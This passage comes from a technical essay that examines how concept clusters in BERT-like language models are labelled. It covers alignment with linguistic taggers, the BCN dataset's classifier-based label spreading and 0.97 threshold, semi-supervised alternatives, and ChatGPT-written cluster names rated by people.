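- *Meaningful clusters without a category.* The example is a cluster of compound words, which people recognize easily but which none of the ten sets lists.
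- *Uninterpretable clusters.* People find no relation between the words.

The paper doesn't give the number of clusters of each kind. But BCN's annotators found only 13% of their sample meaningless, so most of the unmatched clusters probably belong to the first two kinds.

### The same method on seven models

Sajjad and colleagues applied alignment to every layer of seven models, which would have been far too much work for annotators. They counted a cluster as matched if it aligned with any category in their collection, and averaged the results over the layers.

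| Model | Any category | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 13% | 42% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 16% | 43% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 24% | 47% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 18% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 17% | 42% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 17% | 39% |

Cased BERT matches a fine part of speech in only 13% of clusters here, compared with 30% in the earlier study. Part of the gap comes from averaging over all layers, since the lower layers match parts of speech less often. The choice of words probably matters too. Sajjad and colleagues took a second sample limited to words that occur two to ten times, a filter much like the one the earlier study describes, and noticed many proper nouns in it. Proper nouns form clusters of names, which easily match a part of speech.

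The two multilingual models have the highest totals. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned more linguistic properties from many languages. The models' part-of-speech matches partly support this explanation, but much of the total comes from spelling. In XLM-RoBERTa, 25% of clusters match a suffix, and matches with letter strings in general go as high as 48%. Sajjad and colleagues attribute these matches to multilingual models cutting words into many small pieces. A string such as "ome" has no meaning in English. In the BERT study, the program also picked the best-fitting string for each cluster after clustering, which makes a match easier than with a fixed list. A higher total therefore doesn't mean a model is better at language. XLNet has the lowest total but outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks.

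Clusters match WordNet and LIWC categories best in the lowest layers and parts of speech best in the higher ones. WordNet and LIWC categorize a word regardless of its sentence, and BERT's embedding layer starts from a fixed vector for each word piece. Sajjad and colleagues note that the categories and vectors fit each other in the lowest layers because neither depends on context. The weaker match in later layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that BERT loses the words' meanings.

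Combinations of tags explain more clusters than single tags do. Sajjad and colleagues write that combinations of three categories account for a majority of clusters. In their figures for part-of-speech tags, however, one to three tags account for 60% of clusters in multilingual BERT and 65% in XLM-RoBERTa, but only 38% to 45% in the other five models.

Models whose training is known to favour a category provide better evidence that alignment measures something real. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) gave BERT extra training in tagging parts of speech. Close to 84% of its clusters then aligned with a part of speech, compared with at most 23% in the original model. After extra training in judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, fewer than 5% of the clusters in the last layers did. These are large shifts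 in the expected direction, but the tags came from another BERT with the same kind of training, so mistakes shared by the two models would count as matches.

### Program code and its parser

Computer code is well suited to testing alignment because its categories come from a formal grammar. Sharma and colleagues ran a method they call Code Concept Analysis (CoCoA) on three models trained on code. They took each token's category from Tree-sitter, a parser that turns a program into a tree of its parts, such as operators and access modifiers. For valid code, a parser should make far fewer mistakes than a tagger makes on news. A parser can't label meaning, so they used a language model to write those labels.

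The figures below are for the last layer of each model before any extra training, with 350 clusters each.

| Model | Matched at 85% | Matched at 90% | Matched at 95% | Tags covered at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 332 | 328 | 314 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 285 | 274 | 250 | 27.8% |
| UniXCoder | 103 | 96 | 88 | 6.9% |

CodeBERT's match rate of 94% overstates how closely its clusters agree with the grammar, because the 328 matched clusters share only 36 tags, about nine clusters per tag, and the other half of the tags have no cluster. Variable names probably account for many of the matches. A tag for variable names fits a cluster such as "tab1", "sum1" and "ans1", but it leaves out the final "1" that distinguishes this cluster from other clusters of variables.

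Sharma and colleagues emphasize that alignment falls towards the last layers in all three models, but the levels differ widely. In UniXCoder, 27% of clusters match a tag at the 90% threshold, and those matches cover only five tags. Further training to predict the parser's categories raised the number of matched clusters from 96 to 343 and coverage to 67%. So the model is able to represent the grammar. Its original figure was low because it either organized tokens by something else or used the grammar in a way that 350 clusters did not pick up.

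### Four sources of error

The part-of-speech tagger of Sajjad and colleagues scores 96.7 out of 100 on its test set, or roughly one wrong tag in 30. A cluster of 210 noun tokens, the average size in the BERT study, would then contain about seven wrong tags, and the 90% rule allows 21. But the test set is standard text, while the clusters hold rare words from news. If the tagger got 10% of those wrong, such clusters would average 21 mistakes, and about half would lose their label. Mistakes also come in groups, since a tagger that mistags an unfamiliar surname once will probably do it again. And because the taggers build on BERT, a confusion in BERT's vectors can carry over to the tags, so a cluster may align perfectly with a wrong category.

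Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% removes 5% of CodeBERT's matches, 12% of DeepSeek-Coder's and 15% of UniXCoder's. Durrani and colleagues, who require 95%, report that the trends they found across layers hold at other thresholds, but this is little evidence about any single label.

*Several categories at once.* The cluster of cities has three correct labels, and the rule provides no way to choose the most informative one. Conversely, BERT's clusters of percentages and sums of money both get the same label, "cardinal number".

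Small clusters match categories too easily by chance. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only "good" and "great", which counts as a match with "adjective". A clustering with many such pairs would have a high but misleading alignment score.

A cluster can match a tag by chance. Suppose each word type always has the same tag, 30% of types are nouns, and a cluster consists of three types picked at random. All three are nouns with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so about 27 in 1,000 such clusters would match "noun" by chance. Other categories add more chance matches. The next table extends the calculation to larger clusters and to a coarse category that holds 60% of types, assuming every type has equally many tokens.

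| Word types in the cluster | Chance matches per 1,000, category holds 30% | Chance matches per 1,000, category holds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 47 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 4 |

Durrani and colleagues consider only clusters with more than five word types. This guards well against chance matches with fine tags but less well with coarse tags, which is another reason to be cautious about a jump from 30% to 50%. In the BERT study, if no word occurs more than ten times, an average cluster of 210 tokens has at least 21 types, and chance should explain few of the study's 297 matches. Matches are more doubtful for small clusters and for clusters in which one frequent word supplies most of the tokens.

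Real clusters are not random draws, so a better estimate would come from shuffling the tags among word types in the data and counting how many matches remain. Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Sajjad and colleagues report such a count. Bondielli and colleagues used a similar control for classifiers they trained to recognize parts of speech from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They gave each word type a random tag and repeated the test. A classifier that had only memorized words would do equally well with random tags, and they conclude that memorization does not explain their results.

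### Repeatable labels from a closed list

Despite these problems, labels from alignment are easier to reproduce than BCN's human labels. Anyone with the same clusters, tagger and threshold gets exactly the same labels, with no consolidation step to reconstruct, and can recompute them at a different threshold in minutes. Alignment also allows comparisons that would be too expensive with human annotators.

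The method can only return categories from its list. A semantic tagger marks a name as a person, whereas Dalvi and colleagues found separate clusters for baseball players and soccer players. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks structure, because its clusters may correspond to categories that are not on the list.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested how well a token's part of speech predicts whether a frequently active sparse autoencoder feature responds to it. Even merged tags predicted this poorly. Prediction improved for many features in early layers when the researchers combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a new category, "meaningful words". The score was then about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bondielli and colleagues took their tags from a published corpus instead of a trained tagger. They found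 that each part of speech corresponds to a small group of features rather than a single one, and that related categories share some features.

People and taggers also describe the same layer very differently. Most of BCN's human labels are about meaning, which the annotators were told to look for first, but only 96 of the 1,000 clusters matched a semantic tag. This is partly because the semantic tagset has no tag for some concepts, such as ice hockey.

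## Spreading labels from named clusters to new tokens

If the 243 clusters that annotators found meaningful are of average size, they hold about 51,000 tokens. Dalvi and colleagues wanted a larger dataset for studies of BERT and for other language tasks, so they used a classifier to find more tokens for the same clusters in 2 million unused sentences.

### From nearest means to logistic regression

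The simplest rule computes the mean vector of each cluster and assigns a new token to the cluster with the nearest mean. Dalvi and colleagues gave up this rule because their clusters had irregular shapes. Suppose the percentages are spread along a line from 0 to 10, with their mean at 5, while the sums of money sit close together around 12. A new token at 9 lies among the percentages, but it is 4 away from their mean and only 3 away from the money cluster's mean, so the rule assigns it to the money cluster. The border always falls halfway between the means, here at 8.5, however wide the clusters are.

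Logistic regression learns the border from the clusters' members, so in this example it could put the border at 11. Its borders are also straight (or flat, in 768 dimensions), so it could assign tokens to the wrong cluster when one cluster curls around another. Dalvi and colleagues found that it assigned tokens better than nearest means did, but they give no figure for nearest means, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

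The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the vectors of the clustered tokens, each with the number of its cluster.
2. Train a logistic regression classifier to predict the cluster number from the vector.
3. For each new token, compute a probability for every cluster.
4. Pick the cluster with the highest probability.
5. If that probability is at least 0.97, assign the token to the cluster. Otherwise leave it out.

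The classifier first gives each cluster k a score for the token's vector x, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

sₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

Training finds the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. This invented example has three clusters and two new tokens, both of them the number "2.4":

| Cluster | Score in "2.4 million dollars" | Probability | Score in "up by 2.4" | Probability |
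|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of money | 6 | 0.980 | 2 | 0.117 |
| Percentages | 2 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.867 |
| Feminine roles | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.016 |

The first token passes the threshold and gets the labels for sums of money. The second is probably a percentage, but 0.867 is below the threshold, so it gets no label.

Because the threshold applies to clusters and not to labels, it can reject a token whose label is obvious. If a new adverb fits BCN's four clusters of "-ly" adverbs equally well, each cluster gets a probability of about 0.25 and the threshold rejects the adverb, even though all four clusters would give it the same label. Adding the probabilities of clusters with identical labels would keep it.

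### A million labelled tokens

Sentences in the earlier sample averaged 20 tokens, so the 2 million new sentences should contain about 40 million tokens. Of these, 997,195 got a label, or about 2.5%. The published average of 5,731 tokens per label is 997,195 divided by the number of labels, 174. Many tokens have several labels, so the true average is higher.

The tokens are spread very unevenly across entries. One of the four adverb entries has 75,166 tokens, while an entry for fictional persons has 114, all occurrences of five words. The five largest entries hold about a fifth of the dataset. The statistics list about 200 entries, apparently one per cluster, fewer than the 243 meaningful clusters. Perhaps no new token reached the threshold for the others, but Dalvi and colleagues don't say.

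Some of the labelled words are much more common than the words in the original clusters should be. The entry for months has 16,041 tokens but only 37 word types, an average of 434 occurrences each, whereas a word that occurs at most ten times in 250,000 sentences should occur at most about 80 times in 2 million. The original cluster may have contained rare forms, such as unusual abbreviations, and the classifier may then have extended the label to "August" and "October". That would also explain why months is a label at all, given the filter the paper describes.

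QCRI now offers a larger version of BCN on its project page, with 1.7 million labelled tokens in 635,000 sentences and 219 concepts. The page doesn't specify whether the growth came from more annotation, more text or a lower threshold, and it gives no precision figure. A study that uses BCN therefore needs to state which version it used.

### What the 75% precision measures

Dalvi and colleagues report that they trained the classifier on 90% of the "concept clusters" and tested it on the remaining 10%. Its precision on this held-out data was 75%, meaning that 75% of its assignments were correct.

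Read literally, this means the classifier was tested on clusters that weren't in its training data. It can only choose among clusters it was trained on, so it would get every token from a new cluster wrong. The score could reach 75% only if a prediction counted as correct whenever the chosen cluster shared a label with the right one. More likely, the test used a held-out 10% of the tokens within the clusters.

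A later version of the method, in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, supports this reading. Its classifier, ConceptMapper, links the words that most influenced a model's prediction to clusters found in the training data, so that the clusters can help explain the prediction. ConceptMapper also uses logistic regression, and is explicitly described as tested on a random 10% of the tokens. The table shows how often the right cluster was the classifier's first choice, or among its first two or five. There were 600 clusters for parts of speech and 400 for film reviews.

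| Model and task | Layer | First choice | First two | First five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of speech | 12 of 12 | 84.2% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| BERT, film reviews | 12 of 12 | 68.2% | 83.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2, film reviews | 8 of 32 | 49.5% | 68.1% | 86.4% |
| Llama 2, film reviews | 32 of 32 | 66.5% | 82.8% | 94.9% |

BCN's 75% falls between the two BERT results for the same layer. The paper attributes the lower accuracy in the last layer to the vectors crowding together there. This explanation fits BERT, whose accuracy falls steadily from 100% in the lowest layers, but not Llama 2, which does worst at layer 8 and then improves.

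When ConceptMapper is wrong, the right cluster usually ranks close behind its first choice. If BCN's classifier makes the same kind of mistake, many of its errors are confusions between neighbouring clusters, which often share labels. The share of tokens with correct *labels* could then be well above 75%, even before the threshold is applied.

Random splits also make the test easier than the real task. If every word in BCN's clusters occurs at least twice, there is at least a 90% chance that the training data contains another occurrence of a held-out token's word. ConceptMapper's perfect score in the lowest layers shows how much this overlap can help, since a word has nearly the same vector there in every sentence. A stricter test would hold out all occurrences of a word.

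This matters because much of BCN consists of words the classifier never saw in training. A cluster of 210 tokens has at most 105 word types if each occurs twice, but one BCN entry for whole numbers has 2,997 types and one for sport has 2,178. Some original clusters were larger than average, but hardly by that much. The 75% gives little indication of how well the classifier does on such words.

### Calibration and the 0.97 threshold

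The 75% also refers to the classifier before Dalvi and colleagues added the threshold. They write that the threshold improves precision, which is plausible, but they don't report the precision for tokens that pass it, and so give no measured precision for BCN itself.

The 0.97 threshold guarantees at least 97% correct labels only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that its predictions with 0.97 confidence are correct 97% of the time, those with 0.8 confidence 80% of the time, and so on. With perfect calibration, at most about 30,000 of BCN's tokens would be in the wrong cluster, compared with about 250,000 if the threshold made no difference.

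A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant T before computing the probabilities. Researchers choose T so that the probabilities match the accuracy on data with known labels. With T = 2, the scores for "2.4 million dollars" in the example become 3, 1 and 0, and the probability for sums of money falls from 0.98 to 0.84. Sums of money is still the highest-scoring cluster, but its probability is now too low for the token to get a label.

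A more direct approach chooses the threshold from human labels. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyse systems that do this. People label a validation set, the program finds the confidence above which its predictions are accurate enough on that set, and it labels only the data above that level. *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) states the goal formally. If A is the set of items that the program labels and N the number of unlabelled items, then

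maximize |A| / N, subject to (errors in A) / |A| ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable error rate, for example 5%. The same paper compares ordinary probabilities with temperature-scaled ones, and introduces a procedure called Colander that learns confidence scores for this purpose.

Vishwakarma and colleagues conclude that even a seemingly bad model can label a reasonable part of the data accurately. So a classifier with 75% precision could well produce a good dataset. They also conclude that the validation set may have to be prohibitively large. To be 95% sure that at most 3% of a cluster's assignments are wrong, someone would have to check 99 randomly chosen assignments and find no mistakes. For 200 clusters, that makes about 20,000 checks.

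Estimating a single accuracy figure for all of BCN would take much less work. If people checked 400 random tokens and found 90% correct, the true figure would probably be within three percentage points of that. They could also distinguish tokens in the wrong cluster from tokens whose cluster has a bad name.

### What the threshold discards

In this invented example, the classifier has assigned 1,000 tokens, and 75% of the assignments are right:

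| | Confidence at least 0.97 | Lower confidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 285 | 465 | 750 |
| Wrong | 15 | 235 | 250 |
| Precision | 95% | 66% | 75% |

The threshold raises precision to 95%, but it removes 465 correct assignments along with 235 wrong ones. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge this loss and note that using more text can make up for it. More text restores the number of tokens, but unusual and borderline uses of a word stay rare in the dataset because every new sentence goes through the same filter.

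Some clusters also lose more tokens than others. A cluster of dots is easy to tell from everything else, so most of its tokens probably pass. German first names lie close to German surnames and to other first names, so more of them probably fail. The size of an entry is therefore a poor guide to how common its concept is in the news. The remaining tokens also make the clusters look better separated than they are.

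One of QCRI's sample sentences reads "Former NBA player Hickson facing armed robbery charge in August." Only "NBA" and "August" have labels. The other tokens, including "Hickson", are marked "N/A", even though BCN has many entries for surnames. An "N/A" can mean that the classifier was unsure, that the token resembled an unnamed cluster, or that no concept applies, so it would be a mistake to treat these tokens as examples of words without a concept.

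### Tokens that belong to no named cluster

Annotators named only about a quarter of BERT's 1,000 clusters, so most new tokens don't belong to a named cluster. How the classifier handles these tokens depends on which clusters it can choose from, and the paper is ambiguous about this. Dalvi and colleagues write that they trained the classifier on the manually annotated data, which covers at most 279 clusters. But the algorithm they give takes its cluster numbers from the original clustering and computes K probabilities, where K is 1,000 in the rest of the paper.

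A classifier trained on all 1,000 clusters can assign a token to an unnamed cluster, and the program can then drop that token. If the classifier is trained only on the named clusters, their probabilities must add up to 1, so even a token that belongs to none of them gets a best match. The threshold then has to exclude these tokens, and logistic regression is badly suited to this because its confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary.

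To see why, suppose there are only two clusters, percentages at 1 and sums of money at 4, with the border at 2.5. A classifier might compute

p(money) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − 2.5)))

For a typical sum of money at x = 4, the result is 0.953, just under the threshold, so the program would not label it as money. For "Granny", far away at x = 10, the result is 0.9999997, so the program would label it as money with near certainty.

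The closed-class words that the filter removed have no cluster of their own, even with all 1,000 clusters. In QCRI's five samples, words such as "the", "at" and "of" have no labels. This is reassuring, but the samples cover very few tokens. Another safeguard would be to reject any token that is further from the cluster's members than they are from one another.

Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2025) study the same problem with images in *Generalized Fine-Grained Category Discovery with Multi-Granularity Conceptual Experts*. Their unlabelled images may belong to known or new categories, and their method estimates the number of categories as it clusters. They report that it does 3.6% better on average than methods that need the exact number in advance. In BCN, the unnamed clusters are already candidates for new categories.

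### Passing labels along a graph

BCN's classifier learns only from tokens that already have a cluster. Semi-supervised methods also use the arrangement of the unlabelled tokens. Zhu and Ghahramani introduced one of the best known, label propagation, in 2002. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, describes it as a graph in which every item is a node and similar items have strong links. The weight of the link between items i and j is

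wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / α²)

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between their vectors and α controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights at node i gives Pᵢⱼ, the share of influence that j has on i. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the values settle. Every node takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values, f ← Pf, and the nodes with seed labels return to their original values.

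In the following graph, five tokens, A to E, form a chain. A has the seed label "percentage" and E has the seed label "money". The link weights are 0.5 for A–B, 0.5 for B–C, 0.125 for C–D and 0.5 for D–E, and all other links are too weak to matter. The values show how strongly the label "percentage" applies to each token.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
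| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0 |

In round 1, for example, D takes (0.125 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 0.625 = 0.10. B and C end up labelled as percentages and D as money, so the boundary falls at the weak link between C and D. In the final state, every unlabelled node equals the weighted average of its neighbours. Mathematicians call a function with this property harmonic, and Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty base their version of the method on it in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*.

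C has no direct link to A, but gets its label through B. Labels can therefore spread along a long or curved cluster, where assigning tokens to the nearest mean fails. The method assumes that labels change only where tokens are sparse. If the link between C and D had a weight of 1, because the two numbers occur in similar sentences, C would end at 0.43 and be labelled money. A very large α also blurs every border, because it makes all links nearly equal, while a very small α makes each token take its nearest neighbour's label.

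Zhu also assumes that the seeds include every category. If "Granny" joined this graph with only one extremely weak link, to E, it would still be labeled "money", because nothing else would influence it. *Phonetic Classification Using Controlled Random Walks* describes a variant, modified adsorption, that can stop the search through the graph and return a default label, which for BCN could be "no named concept".

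Wrongly labeled seeds are also a problem, because the algorithm resets them to their original labels in every round, so they keep spreading the wrong label. The documentation for *sklearn.semi_supervised.LabelPropagation*, an implementation in the Python library scikit-learn, describes a related method, label spreading, as more robust to noise.

Size would be the main obstacle for BCN. A full table of weights between 40 million tokens would have 1,600 trillion entries. Linking each token only to its nearest neighbours makes the graph far smaller, but finding those neighbours still takes a lot of computation. Tokens from later sentences would also need a separate rule.

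### Seeded K-means and self-training

K-means can also start from labelled examples, called seeds. In 2002, Basu and colleagues proposed using the mean of each category's seeds as the starting centre of its cluster. Seeds can later move to another cluster in seeded K-means, but must stay in their original cluster in constrained K-means.

Suppose tokens at 1 and 6 on a line have the seed label "percentage", a token at 8 has the seed label "money", and three tokens at 2, 7 and 9 are unlabelled. The starting centres are the seed means, 3.5 and 8. Seeded K-means moves the token at 6 to "money" because it is nearer to 8, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 7.5. Constrained K-means keeps that token in "percentage", and the centres settle at 3 and 8. Seeded K-means therefore labels a new token at 5 "money", while constrained K-means labels it "percentage".

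Seeded K-means has corrected the label at 6 if that label was a mistake, and has introduced an error if it was right. Both versions assign tokens to the nearest centre, so they have the same trouble with irregular clusters as the nearest-mean rule. They also need a fixed number of clusters, as Zheng and colleagues note about this family of methods. If a category has no seeds and no cluster of its own, its tokens end up in clusters named for other categories.

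Self-training works with almost any classifier. As Zhu describes it, the classifier learns from the labelled data, labels the rest, adds its most confident predictions to the training data and repeats the process. The method assumes that confident predictions are right.

A nearest-mean classifier shows how self-training typically fails. Suppose the seeds are a percentage at 0 and a sum of money at 10, and two unlabelled sums of money lie at 3.5 and 5.5. The border is at 5, so the classifier wrongly labels the token at 3.5 a percentage, and it is more confident in that label than in its label for the token at 5.5. Adding the mislabelled token to the percentages moves their mean to 1.75 and the border to about 5.9. The classifier then labels the token at 5.5 a percentage too, although it would originally have labelled it as money.

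Co-training reduces this danger by training two classifiers on different features of the same items and letting each label data for the other. It works only if each set of features is good enough to classify the items on its own and the two sets are independent once the category is known. That would be hard for BCN, because BERT's vectors combine a word's spelling, meaning and context. BCN instead stops after one pass, so a wrong assignment can't pull in others.

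### Concepts grown from seed words

More recent work spreads labels from seeds to new examples in other ways. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use only the sign of each number in a token's vector. For a concept such as animals, they start with 50 hand-picked words and score every dimension:

score = max((1 + p − q) / 2, (1 − p + q) / 2)

For each dimension, p is the share of the concept's words with a positive value, and q is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the dimension's score is 0.8. The method keeps only dimensions that score at least 0.75, so p and q must differ by at least 0.5. A new token's score for the concept is the share of these dimensions on which it has the expected sign.

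They tested 175 concepts on four language models and compared each concept with 100 random sets of 50 words. The best dimension for a concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, while 95% of the random sets scored below about 0.65. Neither BCN's annotation nor its classifier has such a control.

The main results use the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a random member of a concept scores higher than a random non-member. The averages are above 0.99, but the vocabulary is so large that many non-members can still score higher than members. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and an average AUC of 0.998 in the layer tested. On average, roughly 54 non-members score higher than a given member, which is more than the concept's 50 listed members. Some of these tokens may belong to the concept but be missing from the list.

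Nalagatla and colleagues also build concepts without a word list. They take one seed token, find the tokens with the most similar signs, and split this neighbourhood wherever the signs disagree. For the seed "France", the procedure separates the capital ("Paris", "Parigi") from similar countries ("Spain", "Italy"). Depending on the model and layer, it finds between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts. The labels come from the seeds, so "France" could become the label of both groups, although it doesn't describe what the members of either group have in common. If this happened routinely, thousands of concepts would be mislabelled.

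All these vectors come from tokens presented alone. In running text, the AUC drops to 0.82–0.96, and about 42% of the dimensions change sign. BCN has an advantage here because its clusters come from words in real sentences.

### Averaged and partial labels for images

In medical imaging, the labels are often findings that a specialist has to identify, such as certain features of an ultrasound scan. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, estimate these findings for unlabelled images. They look up the K most similar labelled images and average their labels, with closer images counting for more:

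estimated label = Σ (1/dᵢ) cᵢ / Σ (1/dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i and cᵢ is 1 if that image shows the finding and 0 if it doesn't. With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, of which the first and third show the finding, the estimate is 1.25 / 1.75, or 0.71. The model then trains on this fraction, so some of the uncertainty survives, whereas BCN turns a probability of 0.98 into a plain label.

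Distances have to reflect the similarities that matter for the task. Yang and colleagues criticize an earlier method for measuring distances with a network trained on everyday photographs, which may miss features that matter in a scan. Their own formula doesn't account for cases where all neighbours are far away. At distances of 100, 200 and 400, the estimate would still be 0.71.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extract features from an image model with a sparse autoencoder and have a language model name them. They regard each name as only a hypothesis, so instead of letting it spread automatically, they have the language model check up to about 1,000 images per concept for the named thing. BCN has no such check on the tokens that join a cluster.

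About half of the images activate the feature strongly. The rest don't activate it, and half of these are chosen to look as similar as possible to the activating ones. Each image is then labelled 1 (present), 0 (absent) or −1 (not annotated) for each concept. Training ignores the −1 entries, so a missing label never counts as evidence that a concept is absent. BCN's "N/A" doesn't distinguish between absent and unannotated concepts.

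The selection still leaves a gap like the one BCN's threshold creates. For common features, the strongly activating images come from the top 5% of those that activate the feature at all, or from the top 500 if 5% is too few. Images that activate it weakly fall into neither group, so the new classifier is given few of the borderline cases where a name is most likely to be wrong.

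## Labels written by language models and judged by people

BCN's classifier can spread a name only after someone has written one, and people named only about a quarter of the clusters in a single layer of BERT. In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) had ChatGPT write the names instead, and three people then rated them. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is old, so its scores are mostly of historical interest, but later studies use much the same rating questions.

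### ChatGPT's names for BCN's clusters

Mousi and colleagues gave ChatGPT a list of each cluster's words and told it to write a short label. The prompt contained no sentences, no examples and no list of earlier labels. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero, so the same list should always get the same label.

BCN's annotators had already judged these clusters. For each one, raters saw a word cloud, some sample sentences and the name ChatGPT had given it, and a majority vote decided each question.

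| Question | Majority answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the name acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| Is an acceptable name accurate or imprecise? | 181 accurate, 60 imprecise | 0.34 |
| Is it better than BCN's label? | 82 better, 121 equal, 58 worse, 8 without a majority | 0.56 |

The paper's headline figure is that 90.7% of the names were acceptable. But an acceptable name could still be imprecise, and only 181 of all 269 names, or 67%, were also accurate. Anyone who wants to use the names as data needs the lower figure. (Three acceptable names are missing from the second row, probably because one rater had rejected the name and the other two disagreed about its accuracy.)

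The raters agreed much less about accuracy than about acceptability. The paper's table gives a kappa of 0.34 for accuracy, while its text gives 0.31. Three quarters of the answers were the same, so chance agreement is about 63%, and either kappa means that two raters agreed on roughly 75% of the names. The three raters must therefore have split on more than a third of the names, and many of the 181 "accurate" names were probably judged accurate by two votes to one. Unlike BCN's kappas, these do at least compare the raters with each other.

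In the comparison with BCN, raters judged ChatGPT's name better or equally good in 75.5% of cases. Excluding ties, they preferred ChatGPT's name in 82 of 140 comparisons, or 59%. If the two sets of names were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's names are better, and fairly good evidence that raters don't find them much worse.

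Even this comparison is flawed, because raters can tell from the format who wrote each label. BCN's labels look like "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", while ChatGPT wrote phrases like "Terms related to ice hockey". Raters might prefer ChatGPT's labels because they like readable phrases, or BCN's because they distrust language models, even when both describe the cluster equally well. Rewriting BCN's labels as phrases before showing them to the raters would have mostly fixed this.

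### Where the names failed

Mousi and colleagues examined the 58 clusters for which raters preferred the human label. A content filter had blocked the request for 10 of them, including a cluster of words about crime and assault. For 8 others, ChatGPT's label missed a grammatical or formal property that the words shared. Adding ten sentences to the prompt improved the names of 11 of the remaining 40 clusters.

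The filter left few clusters unnamed, but they are the kind that researchers look for when they study bias in a model. In a separate task on detecting hate speech, the filter also stopped ChatGPT from naming a cluster of racial slurs. A dataset without these names would make the model look less biased than it is.

The grammatical failures probably affect more than those 8 clusters. ChatGPT named one cluster of verbs in the third person singular "Actions/Events in News Articles". BCN's annotators gave lexical labels, such as abbreviations, to 16.7% of the clusters, or about 45, while ChatGPT gave them to 1.1%, or about 3. ChatGPT therefore gave lexical labels to around 40 fewer clusters, but raters rarely preferred the human label on those grounds. The words in some of these clusters may well share a topic too. For other clusters, the raters may have accepted a name that only seemed right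 next to the word cloud.

This preference for topics comes partly from the prompt. BCN's annotators knew to try other links when they found none in meaning, but ChatGPT was not told to do this. Mousi and colleagues also tried prompts aimed at a specific property, such as spelling or part of speech. These prompts can help, but someone has to know in advance which property to look for, or run every prompt on every cluster and choose among the answers.

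Another group of errors came from missing context. One cluster held the numbers "285", "105" and "481", and ChatGPT named it "Numerical Data" when it had only the list. When it also had sentences about pitches, bowlers and a one-day international, it changed the name to "Cricket Scores". BCN's annotators had identified another cluster as rock bands and artists in the US, but ChatGPT did not arrive at that name even with sentences. Mousi and colleagues left sentences out of the main comparison to save money, so ChatGPT worked without context, whereas the annotators had had sentences for every cluster and a search engine.

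ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 clusters that BCN's annotators had found uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues count this as a success and credit the model's ability to process large amounts of text. But someone could probably find a name for almost any list of news words, and the prompt did not include the option of answering that the words had nothing in common.

 

A control with random word lists would settle the matter, but neither this study nor BCN's own annotation included one. BCN's annotators rejected 36 of 279 clusters as meaningless, while this study has 26 such clusters among 269. The ten missing clusters could therefore all be ones that BCN's annotators had rejected, which would have made the raters' sample slightly easier.

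### 39,000 names, none of them rated

Mousi and colleagues then released a dataset of 39,000 named clusters, the Transformers Concept-Net. They used five models with twelve layers each and 600 clusters per layer. The dataset apparently includes every cluster, since counting the embedding layer as a thirteenth gives 5 × 13 × 600 = 39,000.

The 269 rated clusters come from BCN, whose annotators worked on a separate clustering into 1,000 groups. The raters therefore probably judged none of the 39,000 names. If the 67% accuracy also applied to those names, about 13,000 of them would be imprecise or wrong. The number could be higher, because BCN covers only BERT's last layer. Many clusters in other layers and models share a suffix or a string of letters, and ChatGPT seldom named that kind of property.

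### Context, examples and rules in the prompt

Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with program code. They first had computer science students label 500 clusters by hand, then switched to GPT-4o because labelling more by hand would have taken too much work. Their early prompts contained only the tokens because of limits on how much text they could send. GPT-4o labelled "<" as "Opening Bracket", although the code used it to restrict a type, as in a Java list that may hold only text.

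The final prompt added three things:

- *Context.* GPT-4o received the lines of code in which the tokens occur.
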